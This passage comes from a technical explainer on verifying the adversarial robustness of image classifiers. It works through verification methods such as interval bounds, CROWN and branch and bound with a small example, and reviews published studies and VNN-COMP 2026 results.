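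ε should also be large enough to cover the disturbance the developer has in mind, such as a known error in a camera's sensor. The size of a deliberate attacker's changes isn't known in advance, so for attacks the choice of ε is mostly a convention.

Reporting each image's critical ε avoids the choice. The box for a smaller ε lies inside the box for a larger one, so a proof at one ε also holds for every smaller value, and a counterexample also rules out every larger value. A binary search therefore needs at most eight queries to find the critical ε to the nearest grey level, provided the verifier returns a proof or a counterexample for each one.

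### Counterexamples that are not mistakes

Even a small box can contain a counterexample whose label a person would accept as correct. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, calls such cases false positives. The researchers ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks, with about 1,000 images for each combination of network and ε. They used an ensemble of nine other networks for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10 to judge the altered images, rather than asking people to judge every one, and accepted any label on which roughly 30% of the ensemble agreed.

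The ensemble classified 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9%) as false positives for one MNIST network at ε = 0.03, and 12 of 615 (2.0%) for one CIFAR-10 network. The researchers then inspected the same counterexamples by eye, and their corrections raised the totals to 79 of 695 (11.4%, though the paper prints 12.86%) for MNIST and 35 of 615 (5.7%) for CIFAR-10.

An overly large ε does not seem to be the cause. On all three MNIST networks, the ensemble's false-positive rate was lower at ε = 0.05 than at 0.03:

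| MNIST network | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 6.9% | 5.6% |
| 4 layers | 8.8% | 5.7% |
| 6 layers | 5.1% | 2.8% |

If the boxes contained images from other classes, the rate should have risen. More likely, some of the original digits are ambiguous, as the researchers suggest. A 1 that already resembles a 7 needs very little change to become a reasonable 7.

They therefore relaxed the property to accept any label that the ensemble considers valid for the original image. On the two-layer network, false positives fell to 22 of 682 counterexamples, but the number of images with a proof rose only from 294 to 307. For more than half of the disputed images, the same box apparently also contained a clear mistake, which the verifier found once the excusable one no longer counted. The paper concludes that the standard property is too conservative and can stop verifiers from declaring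 a trustworthy model trustworthy. In this test, the standard property prevented a proof for 13 of 993 images.

### Few-pixel, brightness and contrast changes

A box suits some disturbances poorly. Dust on a lens or a dead sensor element can change a few pixels completely and leave the rest alone. If any three pixels of an MNIST digit may take any value, there are 80,007,984 ways to choose them. Each choice gives a box in which those three pixels range from 0 to 1 and the other 781 are fixed. The neighbourhood is the union of these boxes, so a verifier that accepts only one range per pixel would need a separate query for each box. Testing the 8-bit images directly would mean running the network about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ times, which would take 42 years at a million images a second. With only one changed pixel there are 199,920 altered images, few enough to test them all.

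A brightness change adds the same number b to every pixel, and a contrast change multiplies each pixel's distance from a fixed average by the same factor c. Either way, one number determines the whole altered image. Brightness shifts of up to 8/255 form a line through the middle of the corresponding box, and this line contains at most 17 distinct 8-bit images.

Verifiers built for boxes can handle both brightness and contrast changes. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) do this in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* by putting a layer in front of the network. For brightness, the layer adds an input b to every pixel. The original pixels stay fixed, and b varies within a range. Letting the pixels vary too combines brightness with independent pixel changes. For contrast, the layer multiplies c by values taken from the image, so every image needs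 its own modified network. Combining contrast with independent pixel changes would require multiplying two unknowns, and most verifiers handle only linear operations.

### The Airbus runway classifier

Elboher and colleagues applied this method to an Airbus prototype that recognises objects near a taxiing aircraft. The network took greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, drawn from video recorded on 400 flights, and sorted them into four classes (aircraft, vehicle, person, or no object). It had about 8,000 ReLU units and labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly. Europe's aviation safety agency has indicated that formal verification will probably be one way to meet its rules for such systems. Airbus does not plan to use this network in a product.

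The researchers checked the correctly labelled images with the verifier Marabou, allowing up to 6.25 hours per query and 80 hours per image. For pixel and brightness changes, they report on the 1,097 images that stayed within the 80-hour limit.

| Permitted change | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel by up to 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Each pixel by up to 0.10 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
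| Brightness by up to 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness by up to 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast by up to 10% | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast by up to 50% | 839 | 306 | 0 |

At a pixel limit of 0.05, about 13 grey levels, the proofs cover 17.5% of the full test set. The true robust accuracy could be much higher, since nearly half of the 1,097 images remained undecided. Because larger neighbourhoods contain smaller ones, the researchers could infer about 60% of all results from earlier ones without running the verifier.

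They conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because the box for 0.1 contains every brightness shift of up to 0.1, so a label that holds throughout the box must also hold along the line of brightness shifts. The main finding is the size of the gap, since they proved that the label holds for 98% of images along the line and 1% in the box.

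The word "noise" is misleading here. The paper discusses sensor noise and poor light as its sources, but the verifier searched each box for the worst image, so the 325 refutations do not mean that an ordinary noisy camera would cause 325 errors.

The brightness proofs for large shifts do not cover saturated pictures, because the paper's formula adds the shift b without clipping the result. A pixel of 0.8 can become 1.3, for example, where a real camera would record 1.0.

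### Medical images

In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam did include clipping. They compared pixel-range boxes with brightness shifts, chosen to represent differences in exposure and scanner calibration. They trained a fully connected network and a small convolutional network on chest X-rays with two classes, and another such pair on skin photographs with seven. The images were 28 by 28 pixels, and test accuracy ranged from 69% to 83%. For each network and type of change, they ran both Marabou and α,β-CROWN on 20 correctly labelled images.

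Brightness shifts produced more counterexamples than independent pixel changes did. For the convolutional network on X-rays, the verifiers found 23 under brightness shifts and 1 under independent pixel changes. The researchers conclude that brightness shifts expose more severe failures.

Every brightness shift lies inside the box of the same size, so shifts cannot cause more failures than the box when the two are of equal size. The study used shifts of up to 5 and 10 grey levels but boxes of only 1 to 5, so the extra failures must come from the larger shifts. Still, fairly small, realistic shifts flipped some labels, even though training had included random changes in brightness and contrast.

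The paper also reports that brightness shifts were harder to verify. But at Airbus, proofs for brightness alone took 70 to 84 seconds on average, compared with 315 seconds for pixel changes of up to 0.05. The larger shifts in the medical study may again explain the difference.

The two verifiers never gave conflicting results. Of 320 cases, Marabou left 71 undecided after two minutes each, and α,β-CROWN settled 68 of those, finding 62 counterexamples and 6 proofs. The cases neither could settle were mainly brightness shifts of skin photographs. For ordinary 8-bit images, a shift of up to 10 grey levels can produce at most 21 different pictures, so running the network on each would have given an answer.

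## Proving or refuting that the label holds across the ranges

A pixel-range box contains far too many images to test one by one. A single image in the box with a negative margin refutes decision consistency, so attacks search for one. Proving consistency requires a positive lower bound on the margin over the whole box. Most verifiers try a quick search first and then compute bounds.

We can work through each method by hand on a network with two input pixels and two hidden units. The units are h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁ + 0.3), and the margin of the current label is h₁ + h₂ − c, where c is a constant. The image is (0.75, 0.25), and its box contains every image that changes each pixel by at most ε. Both units depend only on the difference t = x₁ − x₂, which is 0.5 for the image and ranges from 0.5 − 2ε to 0.5 + 2ε in the box. At the image, h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0, so the margin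 is 0.5 − c.

### Searching for a counterexample

Unlike the single-step fast gradient sign method, *projected gradient descent* takes many smaller steps of some size s, recomputes the gradient after each one, and clips every pixel back into its range:

new x = clip(x − s × sign(gradient of the margin at x)).

The search succeeds as soon as the margin drops below zero. Attackers usually repeat it from random starting points in the box, because different starts can lead to different low points.

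With c = 0.35 and ε = 0.1, the gradient at the image is (1, −1), so every step darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. The search ends in the corner (0.65, 0.35), where h₁ = 0.3, h₂ = 0 and the margin is −0.05. The negative margin refutes the property, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on the corner image.

With c = 0.25 and ε = 0.15, the search again lowers t from 0.5. The margin falls to 0.05 at t = 0.3 and then stays there, because h₂ now rises as fast as h₁ falls. The gradient is then zero, so the search stops without finding a counterexample.

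This box contains no image that changes the label, but the search could have ended the same way even if it did. Suppose the network had a third unit, h₃ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.78), and subtracted 40h₃ from the margin. The image (0.9, 0.1), another corner of the box, would then have a margin of −0.25. But h₃ is zero everywhere along the search's path, so the search would take the same steps and miss that image. Only about one random starting point in 450 would lead the search to this corner, and with hundreds of pixels, the region of such starting points can be a far smaller share of the box.

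Searches also miss counterexamples in practice, even when a network has few inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for SobolBox, a tool that samples a network's outputs to look for their extremes and can declare a property true when it finds no violation. On 21 properties of image-generating networks with five inputs each, SobolBox found 10 counterexamples and declared the other 11 properties true. The organisers penalised it for two wrong answers, which is consistent with the two leading tools finding 12 counterexamples.

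### Interval bounds

*Interval propagation* replaces each pixel with its range and computes the range of each unit in turn. With c = 0.25 and ε = 0.15, x₁ lies between 0.6 and 0.9 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.4, so x₁ − x₂, and therefore h₁, lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The input to h₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.1. The margin is then at least 0.2 + 0 − 0.25 = −0.05.

This leaves the question undecided, since the true minimum may be higher than the bound. Here it is higher, because no single image has both h₁ = 0.2 and h₂ = 0. When t = 0.2, h₂ is 0.1. The intervals give each unit's range but don't capture the fact that both units depend on the same pixels. In a deep network, looseness in one layer's bounds carries over to the next, and after ordinary training the final bounds are often too loose to be useful.

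Interval bounds work better in small boxes. With c = 0.35 and ε = 0.05, t stays between 0.4 and 0.6, so h₂ is zero throughout the box and the margin is at least 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05. This proves the label holds and takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

### Linear bounds

*CROWN*, a method from 2018, bounds each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, which lets it keep track of the pixels that units share. If the input z of a ReLU unit ranges from a negative value l to a positive value u, its output max(0, z) lies on or below the line joining its values at l and u, and on or above the line αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. A unit whose input cannot change sign over the box needs no approximation, because it is already linear there.

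The verifier starts from the margin and substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. It uses the lower line for a unit that raises the margin and the upper line for one that lowers it. The result is a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the true margin. As with a linear classifier, its minimum over the box is easy to compute by setting each pixel to whichever end of its range gives the lower value.

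In the example with c = 0.25 and ε = 0.15, h₁ is exactly x₁ − x₂ and only h₂ needs a line. The margin is therefore at least

(x₁ − x₂) + α(x₂ − x₁ + 0.3) − 0.25.

With α = 0, this is x₁ − x₂ − 0.25, whose minimum is −0.05, no better than the interval bound. With α = 1, the pixel terms cancel and the value is 0.05 for every image in the box, which proves that the label holds. For slopes α between 0 and 1, the minimum is −0.05 + 0.1α, so any slope above 0.5 is enough.

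A common rule chooses the slope that minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. The area is 0.005 for slope 0 and 0.125 for slope 1, so the rule gives slope 0 and the proof fails. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts each slope α by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Raising α improves the bound here, so the method would move α towards 1. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any time without risking a false proof.

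### Splitting into cases

When the best lines are still too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into cases and bound each one separately, a strategy known as *branch and bound*. In the example, h₂ is the only unit that can switch:

- If h₂ is on, then t is at most 0.3 and the margin is t + (0.3 − t) − 0.25 = 0.05.
- If h₂ is off, then t is at least 0.3 and the margin is t − 0.25, which is at least 0.05.

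Both cases are positive, so the label holds, and 0.05 is the exact minimum. The second case relies on t being at least 0.3. A verifier that set h₂ to zero but kept the old range for t, 0.2 to 0.8, would get −0.05 again. β-CROWN, a further extension, builds such conditions into the linear bound. When h₂ is off, x₂ − x₁ + 0.3 is zero or negative, so adding β times this quantity to the margin cannot raise it for any β ≥ 0. The sum is still a valid lower bound, and β = 1 gives 0.05.

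For a larger network, the verifier keeps a list of open cases. It discards a case whose bound is positive, stops if it finds a real counterexample, and splits the remaining cases on another unit. Once a case fixes every unit that could switch, the network is linear there, and linear programming finds the exact minimum. The process must therefore end, but k switchable units can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. Tight bounds save time by ruling out large groups of cases before the verifier splits them. For networks with only a few inputs, splitting the input ranges often works better.

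A *sound* verifier never reports a false property as proved, and a *complete* one always proves or refutes the property, given enough time. Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete, since they can fail to prove a true property. Branch and bound is sound and complete for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic. Gradient search cannot prove a property, but any counterexample it finds refutes it.

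### Why some networks take exponential time

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known algorithm solves all such problems in less than exponential time. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, trace the difficulty to the nonlinear activation functions. Linear programming can quickly confirm that a counterexample exists when given the right on-or-off setting for every ReLU, but finding that setting is hard.

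Turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network is one way to show that the problem is hard. Each clause in the puzzle has three alternatives, such as "P or Q or not R", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Let each variable be a pixel, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The example clause becomes the unit max(0, 1 − p − q − (1 − r)), which gives a penalty of 1 if all three alternatives fail and 0 if at least one holds. Pixels can also take values between 0 and 1, so for each pixel x we add a penalty of max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1), which is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1.

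Let the margin be the sum of all penalties minus 0.5. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the corresponding black-and-white image has no penalties and a margin of −0.5. If no assignment does, the penalties for every image total at least 1, because turning a pixel grey adds at least as much to that pixel's own penalty as it removes from the penalty for a failed clause. The margin is then always at least 0.5. A plain mid-grey image has a positive margin, so its label holds at ε = 0.5 exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

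VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built on this principle, half of them from formulas with a solution, so the organisers know the answers in advance. For real classifiers, which are not built from logical formulas, the time needed to check a particular photograph depends mostly on how many units can switch within the box and how loose the bounds are. The theorem does not predict this time.

### What verifiers can settle in 2026

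The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 queries about networks for image recognition, aircraft collision avoidance, power grids and other tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It answered 3,164 queries (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

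The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, show how much of this work needs branch and bound. It runs projected gradient descent, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and gives up if none settles the query. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. It took part in fewer benchmarks, which accounts for some of the gap. On 200 queries about CIFAR-100 classifiers, SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN each found 33 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN also found 127 proofs while SuperSimple found none. The people who set those queries had left out every image that plain CROWN could prove, so a simple tool was bound to find few proofs. The equal number of counterexamples suggests that an ordinary gradient search finds most of the counterexamples that any tool can find.

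The 94% depends on the queries and time limits the proposers chose, so it is not a success rate for image classifiers in general. On 60 harder queries about networks trained to be provably robust, the winner settled 38.

A program that implements a sound method may still have bugs. Under the competition's rules, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect or unsupported answer for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the fourth-placed NeuralSAT, and none for Vibecheck. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug that spoiled the counterexamples it wrote out. False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a counterexample has to produce it, but a false proof goes unnoticed if nobody finds an image that refutes it. To catch false proofs, one benchmark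 includes hidden counterexamples that gradient searches have trouble finding.

### Changing a few pixels completely

The bounds above assume one range per pixel, which does not suit changes to only a few pixels. A 28 by 28 image has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels. A single box that covers changes to any of these sets would let every pixel range from black to white, and no useful classifier gives every image in such a box the same label.

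In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) adapt linear bounds to attacks that change only a few pixels. If at most five pixels may change, the minimum of a linear function is its value at the original image minus the five largest reductions that single pixels can cause. For a linear classifier with 784 weights of size 0.05, those five reductions total at most 0.25, while changing all the pixels could lower the value by up to 39.2. They prove that the function has the same minimum over the *convex hull*, the smallest convex region that contains all the permitted images, so no other convex region containing those images would give a tighter bound.

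When there are many pixels, a simpler region has almost the same volume as the convex hull, but its bound is five times the largest reduction, whereas the hull's is the sum of the five largest. The simpler region's bound is therefore far looser if one pixel matters much more than the others. With the hull's tighter bound, the leading few-pixel verifier, CoVerD, ran 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks.

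CoVerD also avoids checking every choice of pixels separately. It uses a *covering design*, a collection of larger pixel groups such that any permitted set of changed pixels lies inside at least one group. For example, seven groups of three can cover all 21 pairs among seven pixels. If the label holds for every permitted change to the pixels in each group, it also holds for every permitted change to any pair.

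*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) lets some of the changed pixels lie outside the group. A case might specify one of the five pixels that change and let the other four be anywhere. There are only 784 such cases, and a proof for one of them covers every set of five that includes its pixel. If the bound for a case is too loose, the verifier fixes a second pixel, then a third, and passes the case to an exact solver once all five are fixed. With five pixels allowed to change, this method verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier tool.

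### Verifying a whole test set

Computing robust accuracy requires checking every test image, which verifiers usually do one at a time. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen save time by verifying several images together. Merging the images' boxes in pixel space would not work, because even the two closest images in the MNIST test set differ by 0.33 at some pixel, far more than a typical ε. The merged region would contain many images from neither box, some of which might have other labels.

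Their verifier, BaVerLy, instead analyses each box separately up to an intermediate layer, where images of the same class tend to be more alike, and joins the analyses there. If the joint proof succeeds, it covers every box in the group. If it fails, the verifier checks one box that may contain a counterexample on its own, then continues with the others. It also learns which group sizes work best. Verification remains sound and complete. It took 5 hours on average instead of 13, with an average speed-up of 2.3 times and a maximum of 4.1.

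Each image's critical ε is more informative than a verdict at one ε. In the two-pixel example with c = 0.35, intervals proved the label at ε = 0.05 and an image refuted it at ε = 0.1, so the critical ε lies between them. It is exactly 0.075, where t falls to 0.35 and the margin reaches zero. For real networks, Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, speed up the binary search for the critical ε by running queries for several values at once and cancelling those that earlier answers make unnecessary.

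They measured critical ε for correctly classified images on 12 fully connected MNIST networks. For 11 of the networks, the values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve and a few images tolerate much larger changes than the typical one. The statistical test can reject this shape but cannot confirm it. The pattern mostly disappeared after adversarial training. The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly. If that holds more widely, a sample of test images gives a reasonable estimate of a network's robustness on similar new images. An image that was hard to flip on one network was usually hard to flip on others, but there were clear exceptions.

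### The same training with a different random seed

A proof applies to one set of weights, and training the same network again produces different weights. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) tests ten small residual networks that differ only in their *seeds*, the numbers that start the random generator used in training. Each network was trained on MNIST until it reached 99.4% accuracy. Le and Cao ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per query.

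| ε | Average share of images proved | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy across the networks was only 0.057 points. A developer comparing them by accuracy would see almost no difference, even though some might be provably robust on far more images than others.

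These deviations are large partly because the proved share falls steeply as ε increases. The average drops by about 30 points for every increase of 0.001, so a difference between seeds of about 0.001 in critical ε, a seventh of the limit, could produce a deviation of 28.9 points. The seeds would look alike at a much smaller ε, where nearly all images would have proofs, or at a much larger one, where nearly none would. Queries that time out also count as failures, so some of the variation may come from differences in how hard the networks are to verify.

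Le and Cao conclude that many published improvements in certified robustness are unconvincing. They list eleven papers that report gains of at most 9.85 points and no confidence intervals. But Le and Cao trained their own networks in the ordinary way, without the methods that papers on certified robustness typically use to control the margin within a box. The seed could have a much smaller effect with those methods. Their second dataset, photographs of the surface of Mars with or without frost, gave standard deviations between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five values of ε and 11.8 at a sixth. The significance test used only the 11.8. Their advice to report results for several seeds is still sound, since a single training run cannot show how much of an improvement is luck.

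They also tested whether the seeds that gave better results on one half of the test images did so on the other half. On MNIST they did, with correlations of at least 0.97 between the halves. On the Mars photographs the correlation fell as low as 0.31. Each half had only 50 images, and the differences between seeds were mostly small, so chance could explain much of why the correlation was weaker.

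### Training for robustness

*Adversarial training* uses attacks to improve the network. At each step, projected gradient descent searches for a damaging change to each training image, and the training program then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. Madry and colleagues made this the standard approach in 2017, after finding that networks trained on simpler attacks tended to overfit to those attacks. Bosman and colleagues found that adversarial training significantly raised critical ε in most of their tests, on digits, small photographs and traffic signs. It also generally increased the computation needed for verification, so a more robust network can be harder to verify.

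*Certified training* adjusts the weights to improve a proven bound on the margin instead of the result of an attack. Interval bounds are popular for this because they take little enough computation to use at every step. However, they can penalise a network even when its label holds across the whole box. In the two-pixel example with c = 0.25 and ε = 0.15, the interval bound was −0.05 although no image in the box had a margin below 0.05. Training would push the weights away from such a network and towards one with tighter interval bounds, even if the new network were less accurate. Many methods therefore combine the interval bound with the loss from an attack.

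Ladner and colleagues give results for six convolutional networks trained by one such method, MTL-IBP. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of all test images that the network labelled correctly and α,β-CROWN proved robust within 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
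| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Making a network provably robust greatly lowers its accuracy on unaltered photographs. Raising the CIFAR-10 limit on pixel changes from two grey levels to eight lowered the standard network's accuracy on such photographs by 26 points. Even at two grey levels, its accuracy was about 12 points below the 95.3% reached by the ordinary network that Ilyas and colleagues used, though the two networks differ in design as well as training.

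Because of the undecided images, the results don't show whether widening the network helped at ε = 2/255. The wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, and the standard network's from 66.0% to 72.6%. The wide network's lower certified figure may only mean that the network is harder to verify. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 queries ran out of time. At 1,000 seconds each, these timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing.

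These networks are small by current standards. The competition also includes two vision transformers, whose designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are difficult to verify. Each has about 70,000 parameters and labels about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, with 138 million parameters. Bosman and colleagues point out that networks can now have billions, and that verifiers do not scale to the most advanced ones. Developers of such networks have to rely on attacks. The share of images that keep their correct label under an attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may flip more labels.

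## Sensitivity to input changes as a condition number

Branch and bound is too slow for large networks, and a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial input exists. It takes much less computation to measure how steeply a network's scores change near an image, or to limit that steepness during training. Numerical analysts have long studied this kind of sensitivity, which they call conditioning. They distinguish it from numerical stability, though some papers on adversarial inputs use the two terms interchangeably.

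### Forward error, backward error and conditioning

Suppose a calculator returns 1.4 for the square root of 2. The *forward error* is the distance from the correct answer, about 0.014, or 1%. The *backward error* is the smallest change to the input that would make the returned answer correct. Since 1.4 is the exact square root of 1.96, the backward error is 0.04, or 2%.

The *condition number* of a function at a given input is the largest ratio of relative change in the output to relative change in the input, for very small changes. For the square root it is 1/2. The forward error is at most about the condition number times the backward error (Beerens and Higham, *Adversarial Ink*, 2023), so a backward error of 2% in the square root gives a forward error of at most about 1%.

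A function's condition number is the same whichever algorithm computes it, but algorithms can differ in *numerical stability*. With intermediate results rounded to four digits, x(√(x+1) − √x) at x = 500 gives 500 × (22.38 − 22.36) = 10. The equivalent formula x/(√(x+1) + √x) gives 11.18, close to the true value of 11.17. The function is well-conditioned, with a condition number of about 1/2, but the first formula is unstable because its subtraction magnifies the rounding errors in the two roots.

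Adversarial robustness is a matter of conditioning, because the attacker changes the input and the classifier would return the wrong label even with perfect arithmetic. Nguyen and Raff (2018) attribute attacks to "numerical instability" in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, but they mean that the learned function's output changes too much with its input, which is poor conditioning.

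Beerens and Higham treat an attack as a backward-error problem. Backward error measures the smallest input change that accounts for an inaccurate output, and an attacker similarly looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong output.

### The exact relation for a linear score

Let the margin be w·x, and let ‖·‖ stand for Euclidean length. Changing the image by δ changes the margin by w·δ, which is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖ in size and reaches that value when δ points along w. The condition number is therefore

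(‖w‖‖δ‖ / |w·x|) ÷ (‖δ‖ / ‖x‖) = ‖w‖‖x‖ / |w·x|.

As before, the distance to the nearest label flip is |w·x| / ‖w‖. Dividing this by the image's length, ‖x‖, gives |w·x| / (‖w‖‖x‖), which is one over the condition number. If the margin includes a constant b, w·x + b replaces w·x in both the distance and the condition number, and the relation still holds. Similarly, the relative distance from an invertible matrix to the nearest non-invertible matrix is one over its condition number.

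In the earlier linear example, the margin was 0.8 and 784 weights of size 0.05 gave ‖w‖ = 1.4. If the image has a length of 14, as it does when a typical pixel is mid-grey, the condition number is 1.4 × 14 / 0.8 = 24.5. A change of 1/24.5, or 4.1%, of the image's length can therefore flip the label. This is the same distance of 0.57 found before.

The relation also holds for pixel ranges. Beerens and Higham define a second condition number for changes with a separate limit on each pixel. If the limit is the same for every pixel, this number is the sum of the weights' absolute values divided by the margin, or 39.2 / 0.8 = 49. Its reciprocal, 0.020, is the image's critical ε.

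The Euclidean condition number is also one over the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the image and the weights. Random weights are nearly perpendicular to any given image, with a cosine of about 1/√d, so the condition number is typically around √d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388.

### Why a network allows only a local estimate

For a network, the margin divided by the length of its gradient estimates the distance from the input to the decision boundary, but the estimate is reliable only if the gradient changes little between the input and the boundary.

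The two-unit network from the previous section shows how this estimate can fail. Its margin is h₁ + h₂ − c, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁ + 0.3). For c = 0.25, the image (0.75, 0.25) has a margin of 0.25 and a gradient of (1, −1), whose length is 1.41. Dividing the margin by this length puts the boundary 0.18 away. But the margin is at least 0.05 for every image, so the label never flips.

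The estimate can also be too large. For c = 0.05 it is 0.45 / 1.41 = 0.32. Subtracting 40h₃ from the margin, where h₃ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.78), doesn't change the margin or gradient at the image, so the estimate is still 0.32, but the label now flips at a distance of 0.21.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the label, which is the class with the largest score, jumps at the decision boundary however smoothly the scores change. A condition number for the label itself would therefore be useless, because it would be zero away from the boundary, where very small changes do nothing, and infinite on it. The margin has a more informative condition number, which grows without limit as the image approaches the boundary.

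Beerens and Higham instead measure the change in the whole score vector relative to that vector's norm. Adding 100 to every score would greatly reduce this condition number without changing any label or margin. So an image can have well-conditioned scores and still lie very close to the decision boundary.

### Early tests, 2018 to 2023

Beerens and Higham tested how well condition numbers predict attack sizes, using 1,000 correctly classified MNIST digits and a network with 100 hidden units. The correlation between an image's condition number and the relative size of the smallest successful change they found was −0.52. They also tried attacks that change each pixel only in proportion to its own value, which leaves the blank background untouched and looks like uneven ink. The correlations were −0.33 and −0.34 for two versions of this attack.

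They suggest that these correlations are weaker because the changes were larger, which makes the linear approximation less accurate. Using whole score lists may also have weakened all three correlations. A correlation coefficient measures how well a straight line fits, so it would not reach −1 even if attack size were exactly one over the condition number.

Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy had earlier looked at the weights of each layer instead, in *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space* (2018). The condition number of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any input, divided by the smallest nonzero factor. Its lowest possible value is 1, when the matrix stretches every direction equally. The researchers added a training penalty that pushes the condition numbers towards 1, then attacked a convolutional MNIST network with the fast gradient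 sign method. The table gives the highest condition number of any layer and the accuracy under attack.

| Training | Condition number | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.6 | 79.1% | 19.0% | 2.4% |
| With the penalty | 3.7 | 87.6% | 38.5% | 2.8% |
| Adversarial | 121.8 | 95.3% | 92.1% | 87.3% |
| Adversarial, with the penalty | 23.5 | 96.6% | 97.4% | 97.9% |

The penalty helped at the smaller limits and made almost no difference at 0.3. Adversarial training helped far more, yet it raised the condition number sevenfold, so well-conditioned layers cannot be the main source of robustness here. In the last row, measured accuracy rises with ε, which true robust accuracy cannot do, so the single-step attack must have missed adversarial inputs. It may have missed some for the other adversarially trained network too.

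A more basic problem is that a layer's condition number is a poor guide to robustness. A layer that barely responds to a noisy part of the picture has a very high condition number, because its smallest stretch is close to zero, but reducing the effect of noise makes a classifier more robust. Conversely, the weights of a linear score form a single-row matrix, which has only one nonzero stretch and therefore a condition number of 1, even though the score itself had a condition number of 24.5.

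Nguyen and Raff looked at the whole network instead of its layers, in tasks where the output is a number, such as a house price. Their training penalty compares the output at a training point with outputs at random points nearby, and it tolerates as much change as there is between neighbouring training examples. They acknowledge that an average over random points may not adequately cover the region where adversarial inputs lie. This weakness is serious in high dimensions, where the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. They also note that earlier penalties on a classifier's gradient in effect penalise an absolute condition number, which compares actual changes instead of relative ones.

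Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints*, trained compressed networks while keeping every layer's condition number below a limit. They tested VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with single-step changes of up to 0.006, about one and a half grey levels. With a limit of 1.1 and half the usual number of parameters, the network labelled 52.1% of the altered images correctly, compared with 46.4% for an ordinary network. Networks with condition numbers of exactly 1 did worse than the ordinary network. The compressed one scored 41.6%, and two full-size ones scored 45.1% and 41.2%.

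### Lipschitz certificates

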